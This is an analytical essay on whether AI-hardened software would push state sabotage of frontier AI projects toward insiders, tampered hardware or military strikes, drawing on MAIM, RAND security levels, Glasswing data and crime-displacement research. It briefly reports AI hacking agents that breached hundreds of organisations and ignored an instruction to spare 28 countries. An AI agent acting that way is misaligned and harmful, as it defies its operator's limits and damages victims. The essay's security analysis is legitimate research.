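# If AI Hardens Software: Whether Sabotage of AI Projects Shifts to Insiders, Hardware and Physical Attack

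## Sabotage of AI projects and the argument that hardening redirects it

Sabotage of an AI project means deliberately damaging, degrading or delaying a rival's work on advanced AI. The most important rivals are states, above all the United States and China. The usual motive is fear, since a government that expects a competitor's AI to bring overwhelming power may want to slow the project before it succeeds. So far, the cheapest and most deniable method has been network intrusion, or breaking into the target's computers remotely through flaws in their software or configuration.

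AI may close that route, because models that find software flaws for attackers also find them for the people who write and run the software, who can then fix them. "Hardening" means any measure that makes an attack more difficult or less likely to succeed. A state whose hackers can no longer get in might give up, or it might bribe an employee, tamper with equipment on its way to the site, pay someone to start a fire, or launch a missile. The worry is that these substitutes carry a greater risk of war than hacking did.

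### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is a private or state-backed organisation that trains the most capable AI models. Its staff write the code, plan the training and carry a good deal of know-how in their heads. Training turns data and computing power into model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. It runs on specialised chips, often hundreds of thousands of them, in data centers that need electricity and cooling equipment.

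An attacker can target any of these parts, with different results. Weights and code are files that a project can copy, so deleting them may achieve little, but altering them unnoticed could waste months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists other possibilities, including planting bad training data on the internet, interfering with a data center's power supply or with chip manufacturing, and attacking the data center by military means.

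The physical parts of AI projects are very large and very concentrated. The research group Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China also puts a lot of money into single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives an estimate of $6.4 billion for a campus in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI based its timeline for that campus partly on a model of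 the cooling equipment and partly on satellite images, which a hostile air force could also use.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) concludes that AI development is highly vulnerable to state sabotage. Data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", and powerful states could block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Better software would help with the lax security only where the weakness is in software, and would leave the buildings and supply chains as exposed as before.

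Most of these assets belong to private companies, so it is unclear what a government would do if someone attacked them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field of AI security most needed. They ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the United States has never said how it would respond to such an attack, so an adversary may reasonably judge the risk acceptable.

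### Sabotage, espionage and two kinds of secrecy

Sabotage reduces an AI project's ability to work, while espionage takes information and leaves the project running. A spy who copies a model's weights seriously harms the owner, but the owner still has the model and can go on training the next one.

Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) observed in *Sand in the gears*, a study of sabotage in world politics, that spies and saboteurs both need to get in unnoticed, and that a spy's findings show a saboteur where to strike. Once inside, a spy wants to stay hidden and keep collecting information, whereas a saboteur eventually causes visible trouble and may lose access as a result. An AI company that finds an intruder in its systems may therefore be unable to tell whether it has caught a spy or a saboteur.

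Rovner and his colleagues define sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". They use "friction" to mean the ordinary troubles of any organisation, such as technical faults and quarrels at work. A saboteur makes these worse, and part of the damage is that colleagues begin to doubt their machines and one another. The victim may also struggle to tell sabotage from bad luck. This should be especially hard in AI, because large training runs often fail without sabotage.

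A missile strike does not fit this definition, because it comes from outside and is not concealed. Ken Watkin, a former Judge Advocate General of the Canadian Forces, noted in *Intelligence Wars* (2026), a post for the law-of-war site Articles of War, that no treaty defines sabotage, though he too would not ordinarily apply the word to open conventional attacks. People who write about AI tend to use it more broadly, for any hostile act meant to stop or slow a project, including airstrikes. The broad sense is more useful for asking what hackers' employers would do if hacking were blocked, because they might turn to airstrikes.

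DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for the US Congress, sets out the official American distinction between two kinds of secrecy that people confuse in everyday speech. The attacker hides the act itself in a clandestine operation and hides the sponsor in a covert one, where the act may be obvious. An engineer acts clandestinely if they spoil a training run so that the model comes out mediocre and nobody asks why. A fire at a data center's substation is covert if investigators cannot tell who sponsored it. An operation can be both, and US Army doctrine quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) allows for this in special operations.

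The distinction matters for what happens if hackers lose their access. Network intrusion can be clandestine throughout, and so can the work of an insider, a person with authorised access who causes harm knowingly or because someone has deceived them. Arson and bombing can at best be covert, because they leave a scene to investigate and the public will want to know who was responsible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

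The best-known account of why states would sabotage AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds AI far more capable than any human may be able to dominate all others if it keeps control of the system, and will endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, so no state should expect a bid for dominance to work. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on the nuclear-age term "mutual assured destruction".

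Their proposal includes an escalation ladder, an ordering of hostile acts from mildest to gravest. It has five rungs:

1. **Espionage.** A state finds out what its rival's project is doing and how far along it is.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the project, or hackers quietly degrade its training runs.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The state openly disrupts the project through the network, for example by disabling the cooling or power on which its chips depend.
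4. **Kinetic attack.** Military force damages or destroys data centers.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer cyberattacks because they expect them to cause little diplomatic fallout. They call kinetic attacks, the fourth rung of their escalation ladder, "likely unnecessary", though the attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026 have since made that rung less hypothetical. They also put insiders and hackers on the same rung. If that is right, a state that replaces a hacker with a bribed engineer has not escalated.

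The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja concede in their later reply to critics. Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act first, when AI systems in the rival state begin designing their own successors without human researchers. The ladder lets a state signal growing alarm in steps before it does anything drastic. Barnett and Scher, who call a similar arrangement "Threat of Sabotage", think it would be more stable if the ladder had no large jumps in severity.

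Hardened software could create such a jump. Without hacking, the second rung still has insiders, but the third is nearly empty, and the next step up is military force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other forms of sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missiles, which they call "dangerously unstable". This conclusion requires the other forms of sabotage to fail as well, and software that nobody can hack does not by itself stop a bribed engineer.

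### The argument in five premises

A channel, in what follows, is any of the routes by which sabotage can reach a project: the network, an insider, tampered hardware, a hired proxy, or a military strike. Displacement is a blocked attacker's switch to another channel, target, time or place, as opposed to giving up. With those two words the argument that hardening redirects sabotage can be put as follows:

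1. AI makes network intrusion into AI projects much harder.
2. The motive to sabotage those projects survives.
3. Blocked attackers switch to another channel.
4. Attacks through the remaining channels are easier to attribute.
5. Those attacks are also more escalatory, meaning likelier to provoke a stronger response.

The first premise is about technology and may hold for only some projects. Hardening also takes time and money that a project would otherwise spend on research. Whether projects should harden at all is disputed, since Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation.

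On motive, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, because that is their job. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), saw less reason for drastic action. They questioned whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a project which automated its own research could turn a lead of months into one that the other side could never close. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubted that the risk of losing a project to sabotage would deter a determined state from pursuing one. That objection, if it holds, counts against MAIM as a way to keep the peace, but it doesn't show that states would refrain from sabotage.

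A more serious difficulty is that a state with a motive for sabotage will accept only so much loss and risk to carry it out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow that states might try cyberattacks, though they are unsure these would work. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival visibly on the verge of a decisive advantage, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The second premise is therefore easy to accept if it means only that states would keep hacking if they could. But the third premise requires a state to want the damage badly enough to risk its agents, spend money or accept danger.

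There is still some reason to expect saboteurs to switch methods. Gekker and colleagues warn that attackers can easily get around strong defences in one part of an AI system by going through another, and they report that foreign services already pursue American AI through human sources and supply chains as well as through the network. Attackers can also use one channel to open another. Rovner and colleagues point out that a human agent can open up a well-secured computer system that has no technical flaw to exploit. But Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that, as each side uses up its methods and the other defends against them, the number of workable forms of sabotage might fall towards zero. Hardening would then leave saboteurs with nothing to switch to.

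The fourth and fifth premises, on attribution and escalation, are separate claims. Attribution covers who carried out an attack, who ordered it, and whether a government will say so publicly. The contrast with hacking may be smaller than it looks, since according to Gekker and colleagues, the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. Escalation concerns how the victim responds. A recruited engineer might be hard to trace and, even when caught, provoke a much weaker response than a missile, which is easy to trace.

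The two premises may even work against each other, because an attack that can be traced can also be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, and they are right for their purpose, since a state that fears sabotage may hold back its AI project whoever the saboteur might be. But deterring the saboteur does depend on attribution, because the victim has to know whom to punish.

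Hardening could raise or lower the risk of an armed clash, depending partly on how many physical attacks replace network intrusions. As a hypothetical example, if ten intrusions in a decade each had a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a clash, the expected number of clashes would be 0.1. If two physical attacks replaced them, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the expected number would double to 0.2. But if fear of exposure then cut the physical attacks to one every two decades, it would fall to 0.05 per decade, half the number expected from the intrusions.

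## How far AI is making network intrusion harder

The first premise is that AI makes network intrusion into AI projects much harder. "Harder" has to mean a higher cost per successful intrusion, because no large software system is free of flaws and a state can afford to keep trying. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs about *c/p*. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs about $10 million. Hardening that cut the success rate to one in fifty would raise that cost to $50 million. But if AI also cut the cost of an attempt to $100,000, each success would cost only $5 million, and intrusion would be easier than before the hardening.

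A project therefore counts as hardened only if its defences have improved faster than attacks have become cheaper. Besides money, a state has to weigh the time an attack takes and the risk of exposure. A failed attempt may reveal a secret software flaw that the state's hackers could have used elsewhere.

### How AI can harden software

Attackers get in by writing an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to do something the programmers never intended. The defender's best chance is to find the flaw first. An AI model can read the source code, look for places where an unexpected input would break the programmer's assumptions, and test such an input. Older tools mostly try huge numbers of inputs without understanding the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code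 that automated tests had run five million times.

AI models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. A few months later Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview.

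The next step is to patch the flaw, which means changing the code to remove it. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Claude does this in the company's own product by tracing the flaw to its root cause, searching for the same mistake elsewhere, and writing the smallest change that fixes it, along with a test that will fail if the flaw returns. A human then reviews the result. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so this review is still necessary.

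A more thorough remedy is to rewrite old code in a safer language. In C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data they shouldn't be able to reach. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and most of the entries with published details are memory errors. But a rewrite would not have helped with the flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders skip the login and become administrators.

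Formal verification goes further by producing a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The proof covers only what the specification mentions, so an attacker can still look for something the specification's writers forgot. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put both formal verification and AI that writes more secure code among the top ten priorities for AI security.

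AI can also monitor a network for unusual behaviour. Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. But people have to act on the alerts, and *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described defenders struggling with false alarms as well as real attacks.

### Why finding is not fixing

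Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a defender finds it. For open-source software, the German security consultancy SRLabs lists the remaining steps: the maintainers, often volunteers, accept the report, merge a fix and ship a release that contains it, and users install that release. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up any of these steps.

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of how much this matters. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026 with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. The partners search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

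Only the open-source work is visible from outside. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's first figures in May, which can be set beside those for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
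| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

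The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Many of the public entries show little more than a date and a coded fingerprint that Anthropic can later use to prove what it knew.

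Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries whose status reads "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The larger number is the better guide to how much software has become safer. The 37,966 figure is not a fair base for a fix rate because it is the number of candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 6,009.

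Some of the unreviewed candidates will turn out to be worthless. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl looked at 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Another six described real but minor ones. Reviewing each such report takes hours that a maintainer could have spent on a serious flaw.

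More seriously, VulnCheck's count leaves out the partners, who can fix their own software without telling anyone. Anthropic put the partners' verified flaws at 129,000 or more between April and July, against 5,500 from its own open-source scanning through October. On those numbers, the part of Glasswing that outsiders can measure covers about 4% of the verified flaws. The partners may well have fixed most of the rest, but Anthropic's total counts discoveries, and outsiders cannot check how many led to patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained about the missing details when the May figures came out.

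Some evidence suggests that companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers do. Users of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but defenders may instead have fixed them before attackers could exploit them.

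### AI on the attackers' side

AI models that can find flaws for defenders can also write exploits for attackers. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. In May 2026 Google said it had stopped hackers who had used a model to find a previously unknown flaw and were planning to exploit it on a large scale, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

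Patches can help attackers. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI makes this easy. Anyone who has not yet installed the update is then exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports the security firm Rapid7's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. An organisation that installs updates once a month would be too late for many of these flaws.

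*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign from late August that the security company GreyNoise investigated. One operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The model was cheap and anyone can download it. The agents ignored an instruction to leave 28 countries alone.

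By November, attacks of this kind had become common. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reported that the FBI had warned about Artex, a free program that coordinates AI agents, after some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. One group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Firms that help victims recover were turning work away. Google found that hackers had used a similar program, Cairn, in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector, so the targets extend beyond schools and small businesses.

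These tools suit some kinds of sabotage better than others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. But *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from Amazon executives that attackers can blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces. Suspicious activity would be a serious problem for a saboteur who wants to degrade training runs quietly for months, but would matter much less in an open attack on a data center's cooling. Hultquist also warned that state-backed hackers might disrupt critical systems before defenders could intervene. AI may therefore have made overt cyberattacks easier before making covert sabotage easier.

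### RAND's five security levels

Schools and aerospace suppliers are a poor guide to how well a frontier AI project could defend itself. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which proposed five security levels for AI developers. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with modest resources.
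3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

The fourth and fifth levels matter most here because a state that feared a rival's AI project would make attacking it a high priority. RAND judged in 2024 that a developer could not reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. RAND was concerned with theft of the weights, so a high level on this scale would not by itself show that a project could withstand sabotage. A company could protect its weights well and still run its cooling on vulnerable software.

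More recently, Gekker and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2024 levels, concluded that AI companies still face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies and pay for protections that make no commercial sense. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from this advice. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with that conflict in mind. If Gekker and colleagues are right, even the best-funded companies have not reached the fifth level.

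### Why one project could harden faster than everyone else

A frontier project has advantages that most software users lack. It can rewrite its own code and install a patch the same day, without waiting for a volunteer or persuading millions of customers to update. It can cut its most sensitive machines off from the internet. If it trains the models itself, it can search its systems with a model that attackers do not have yet. Anthropic has said that the open-source projects it scanned underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it has committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future. The company could also repair its own copy of a program before the public version is fixed.

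An AI project's suppliers are hardening their systems too, since Glasswing's partners include companies that make chips and operating systems and provide cloud services. The launch partners are overwhelmingly American, so a Chinese project would benefit from fixes to widely used software but would have to arrange much of the work on its own systems itself. American projects might therefore become hard to hack first, and the United States could still use network intrusion against Chinese projects after China had lost that option.

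Even a very well-defended project would depend on organisations that harden more slowly. For example, it could be easier to stop a data center's chips by hacking its electricity supplier than by attacking the data center itself. Attackers can also use stolen passwords to get into systems that run secure software. Sabin reported that hackers had used Artex to steal credentials for AI models, which they then used to power further attacks. Better code also wouldn't stop someone who deceived an employee or tampered with equipment before delivery.

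### Whether the first premise holds

The premise that AI hardens software is false for software in general as of December 2026. Attackers need less skill and time than they did a year ago, and maintainers are falling further behind on repairs. The premise is plausible for frontier AI projects because, unlike a school, they can fix flaws as quickly as they find them, but there is no good public evidence that breaking into one is now harder for a state.

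The forecasts are more favourable to defenders. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, wrote for Google that code will be "more difficult to exploit than ever" once developers build AI into their everyday work, but that the transition will be dangerous. Anthropic expects much the same. The security leaders interviewed by Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, thought in March that attackers would have the advantage for about two years, until about early 2028. These forecasters sell security products or AI models, but their reasoning is sound. A program has a limited number of flaws, and if developers remove them faster than new code adds more, attackers will have fewer left to find.

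If the backlog of unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard began to shrink while scanning continued, that would be an early sign of the change. Exploits for fully updated software would also become more expensive. For AI projects, the most convincing evidence would be a test in which professional attackers with a state's resources and patience tried to break into one and failed. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked standards for such tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

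## Displacement: when blocked attackers switch and when they give up

The third premise is that if a frontier AI project became too hard to hack, the state employing the hackers would attack through another channel. Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, asking whether better locks on one street prevent burglaries or move them to the next street. Economists have asked the same about terrorists. Studies of ordinary crime mostly find no sign of a switch, but terrorists do seem to have switched. A state that feared losing everything to a rival's AI would probably behave more like terrorists than like ordinary criminals.

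### What counts as displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a series of guides for American police, lists five things that a blocked offender can change in order to carry on. For a state whose hackers can no longer get into an AI project, they might look like this:

- Method: the state bribes one of the project's engineers.
- Target: the hackers break into the project's electricity supplier.
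- Place: they attack a less well-defended data center that the project runs abroad.
- Time: they wait for a period when the project's defences are weaker.
- Offence: the state stops trying to damage the project and steals technology to speed up its own.

Of the five ways an attacker could respond to hardening, only a change of method has to involve a new channel. A state could respond in the other four ways and still only hack.

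An attacker can also adapt by finding a way round the new defence without changing much else. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) mentions spammers who change a server's address after defenders blacklist it. If one state gives up attacking a project and another starts, criminologists call this replacement, because no attacker has switched.

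Researchers find it hard to observe attackers giving up, because an attack nobody attempts leaves no record. Attackers sometimes stop attacking unprotected targets too, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The attackers may not know how far the new protection extends, or may decide the remaining targets aren't worth the trouble. A state that lost access to one AI company might assume the others had also improved their defences.

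Displacement can still leave the victim better off. The police guide calls it benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones would have done, and malign if they do more. A shift from ten network intrusions to one bribed engineer might be benign, but a shift to an airstrike would almost certainly be malign.

The discussion so far assumes that an attacker uses one method at a time, but attackers can also combine methods. In *A transformation of political violence?*, Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri (2026) borrow a distinction from economics. Two tactics are substitutes if using more of one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if using more of one makes the other work better. They compared data on terrorist attacks with data on civil wars to see whether rebels had replaced battles with attacks on civilians. They found little strict substitution and more evidence that rebels increasingly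 did both. In Sri Lanka, for example, the Tamil Tigers fought a conventional war in the north while their suicide bombers in the capital drew government forces away from the front.

If hacking and human agents are complements, hardening the network protects against both. For example, hackers who can read a project's internal messages can tell a recruiter which engineers have access to the training runs, which the recruiter would otherwise have to guess.

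### Why most criminals don't switch

The best-known review of displacement in ordinary crime is by Guerette and Bowers (2009). They started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of these, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and many allowed several, which gave over 570 checks in all. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each was consistent with either effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results:

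| What the offender might change | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare how much crime moved to nearby areas with how much the measure prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented.

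The 22% figure for changes of method matters most for sabotage, and it rests on just 11 positive results out of 49. It is the share of checks that found any sign of a switch, not the chance that a blocked offender will switch methods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to settle the matter. Evaluations can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that victims rarely notice or report, and sabotage that looks like bad luck would be just as easy to miss.

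According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders switch depends mainly on their motivation, their skills, and the other opportunities within reach. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket won't cross town to steal from another. When banks in New York and Los Angeles made cash machines safer in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that the robbers had moved on to banks or other victims. Career criminals are more likely to look for new opportunities and learn new skills, but they need time to do so and prefer methods close to the ones they know.

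A large state is an extreme case on all three counts. It may think its survival is at stake, it already employs hackers, spies and an air force, and an AI project offers it many points of attack, so the 22% figure is probably too low for it. But the preference for familiar methods should apply to government agencies too. A hacking unit that loses access to an AI company will probably try to hack the company's suppliers before the state considers a missile strike.

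Online crime recovers quickly when switching is easy. "Booter" services charge a small fee to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracked attacks after police in several countries seized many of these services at once. The number of attacks dropped but recovered in about six weeks, perhaps because customers moved to new services. A second round of seizures had almost no effect. The seizures reduced the supply of attacks but not the demand for them, much as hardening a project's software blocks one kind of attack without removing a hostile state's motive. But a state would take far longer than six weeks to recruit one of the project's engineers, and if the rivals are only months apart, that delay could itself help the project a lot.

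### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

Terrorists resemble state saboteurs more than shoplifters do, because they plan ahead and pursue a political goal. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. They modeled how the number of attacks of each type varied with recent numbers of the other types, then tested whether these numbers shifted when governments introduced a new security measure.

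Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. Strengthening embassy security also reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes how attacks on embassy grounds became rarer while attacks on American diplomats elsewhere became more common.

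The switch away from hijacking makes sense because other kinds of hostage-taking could also bring ransom, the release of prisoners, and publicity. But it made things worse, since the kidnappings of the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings had. By the end of the decade, hijackers had also found ways around the metal detectors, including plastic guns.

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for sound evaluations of counter-terrorism measures and found seven. From the pooled results on airport security, it estimated that the measure prevented about 6.3 hijackings per period, usually a quarter, and added about 6.8 attacks of other kinds. The overall effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The US Justice Department nevertheless rates airport screening as "promising" on its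 CrimeSolutions website, because it counts only hijackings. Judging AI security only by the number of network intrusions would likewise miss any attacks that shifted to other methods.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the seven studies, and most of the seven used the same chronology of attacks. Lum and her colleagues warned that their averages were only illustrative. Kidnappings might have increased in the 1970s for unrelated reasons. For embassies, the pooled results showed no clear effect.

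Hijackers faced other changes besides metal detectors. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that US authorities caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976, and that those sentenced from 1972 to 1974 got almost 30 years on average. Some would-be hijackers may therefore have given up for fear of prison, but when Lum and colleagues reviewed Landes's figures, they found no clear effect from longer sentences.

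Governments should be about as willing as terrorist groups to change methods, but less willing to switch to one that everyone can see, because they could lose cities, trade and armed forces to retaliation. Terrorists usually want everyone to know about their attacks, and many have little to lose if someone retaliates.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment card fraud shows how attackers respond to a strong technical defence. A chip makes a card very hard to counterfeit but doesn't protect online purchases. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, compared several countries that had adopted the EMV chip standard. In Britain, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010 and fell to £24.2 million by 2017. But by then criminals were taking £409.4 million a year through remote purchases, most of them online, and total card fraud was 55% higher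 than in 2010.

Some of this increase would have happened without chips, because people were buying more online. As a share of spending, British card fraud fell slightly over the same years, from 7.4 to 7 pence per £100. According to American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?*, online fraud in the United States was growing regardless of chip cards. But King's American figures suggest some displacement. Between 2015 and 2016, as chips spread, fraud in face-to-face purchases fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100, while fraud in remote purchases rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. Growth in online shopping cannot by itself explain the rise in remote fraud, because these figures are relative to spending.

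Fraudsters also kept to their old method where they could. In Australia, counterfeiting increased after most shops had switched to chip cards, because cash machines did not have to accept chips until the end of 2016. France later reduced online fraud as well, by having banks and shops check buyers' identities. Total card fraud there fell by nearly 10% in 2017, although cheque fraud rose by 9%. In Britain, nearly a quarter of all payment fraud in 2017 involved tricking people into sending the money themselves. This technique works however secure the card is, but 2017 was the first year of data, so nobody can say how many of these criminals had previously counterfeited cards.

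Card fraud shifts easily from one method to another because stolen money is worth the same however a criminal gets it, and switching from counterfeit cards to online purchases adds little risk. A state's methods of sabotage differ enormously in risk, and a missile strike differs from hacking in more than expense. The card study is therefore a better guide to whether a state would move from hacking an AI company to deceiving its staff than to whether it would go to war.

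### A model of the attacker's choice

Scholars of foreign policy generally assume that governments can switch too. *The Democratic Peace and Substitutability During International Crises* (DeRouen and Goldfinch, 2007) recounts Most and Starr's argument from the 1980s that a state can deal with the same problem in more than one way. *A Model of Foreign Policy Substitutability* (Morgan and Palmer, 2000) derives a more specific prediction, that when one policy becomes more efficient, a state should spend less on the others. By the same logic, a state whose hacking becomes less efficient should spend more on other methods. The most obvious example is Iran's enrichment programme, which its enemies attacked with malware and later with bombs.

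A simple model shows when a state would switch and when it would stop. For each channel, the attacker estimates

*pV − c − aR*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value to the attacker of stopping the rival, *c* is the cost of the operation, *a* is the chance that the victim blames the attacker, and *R* is the cost of the retaliation that would follow. The attacker picks the channel with the highest result and does nothing if all the results are negative. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units:

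| Channel | *p* | *c* | *a* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Insider | 0.35 | 10 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Hardware | 0.3 | 15 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Proxy | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 50 |
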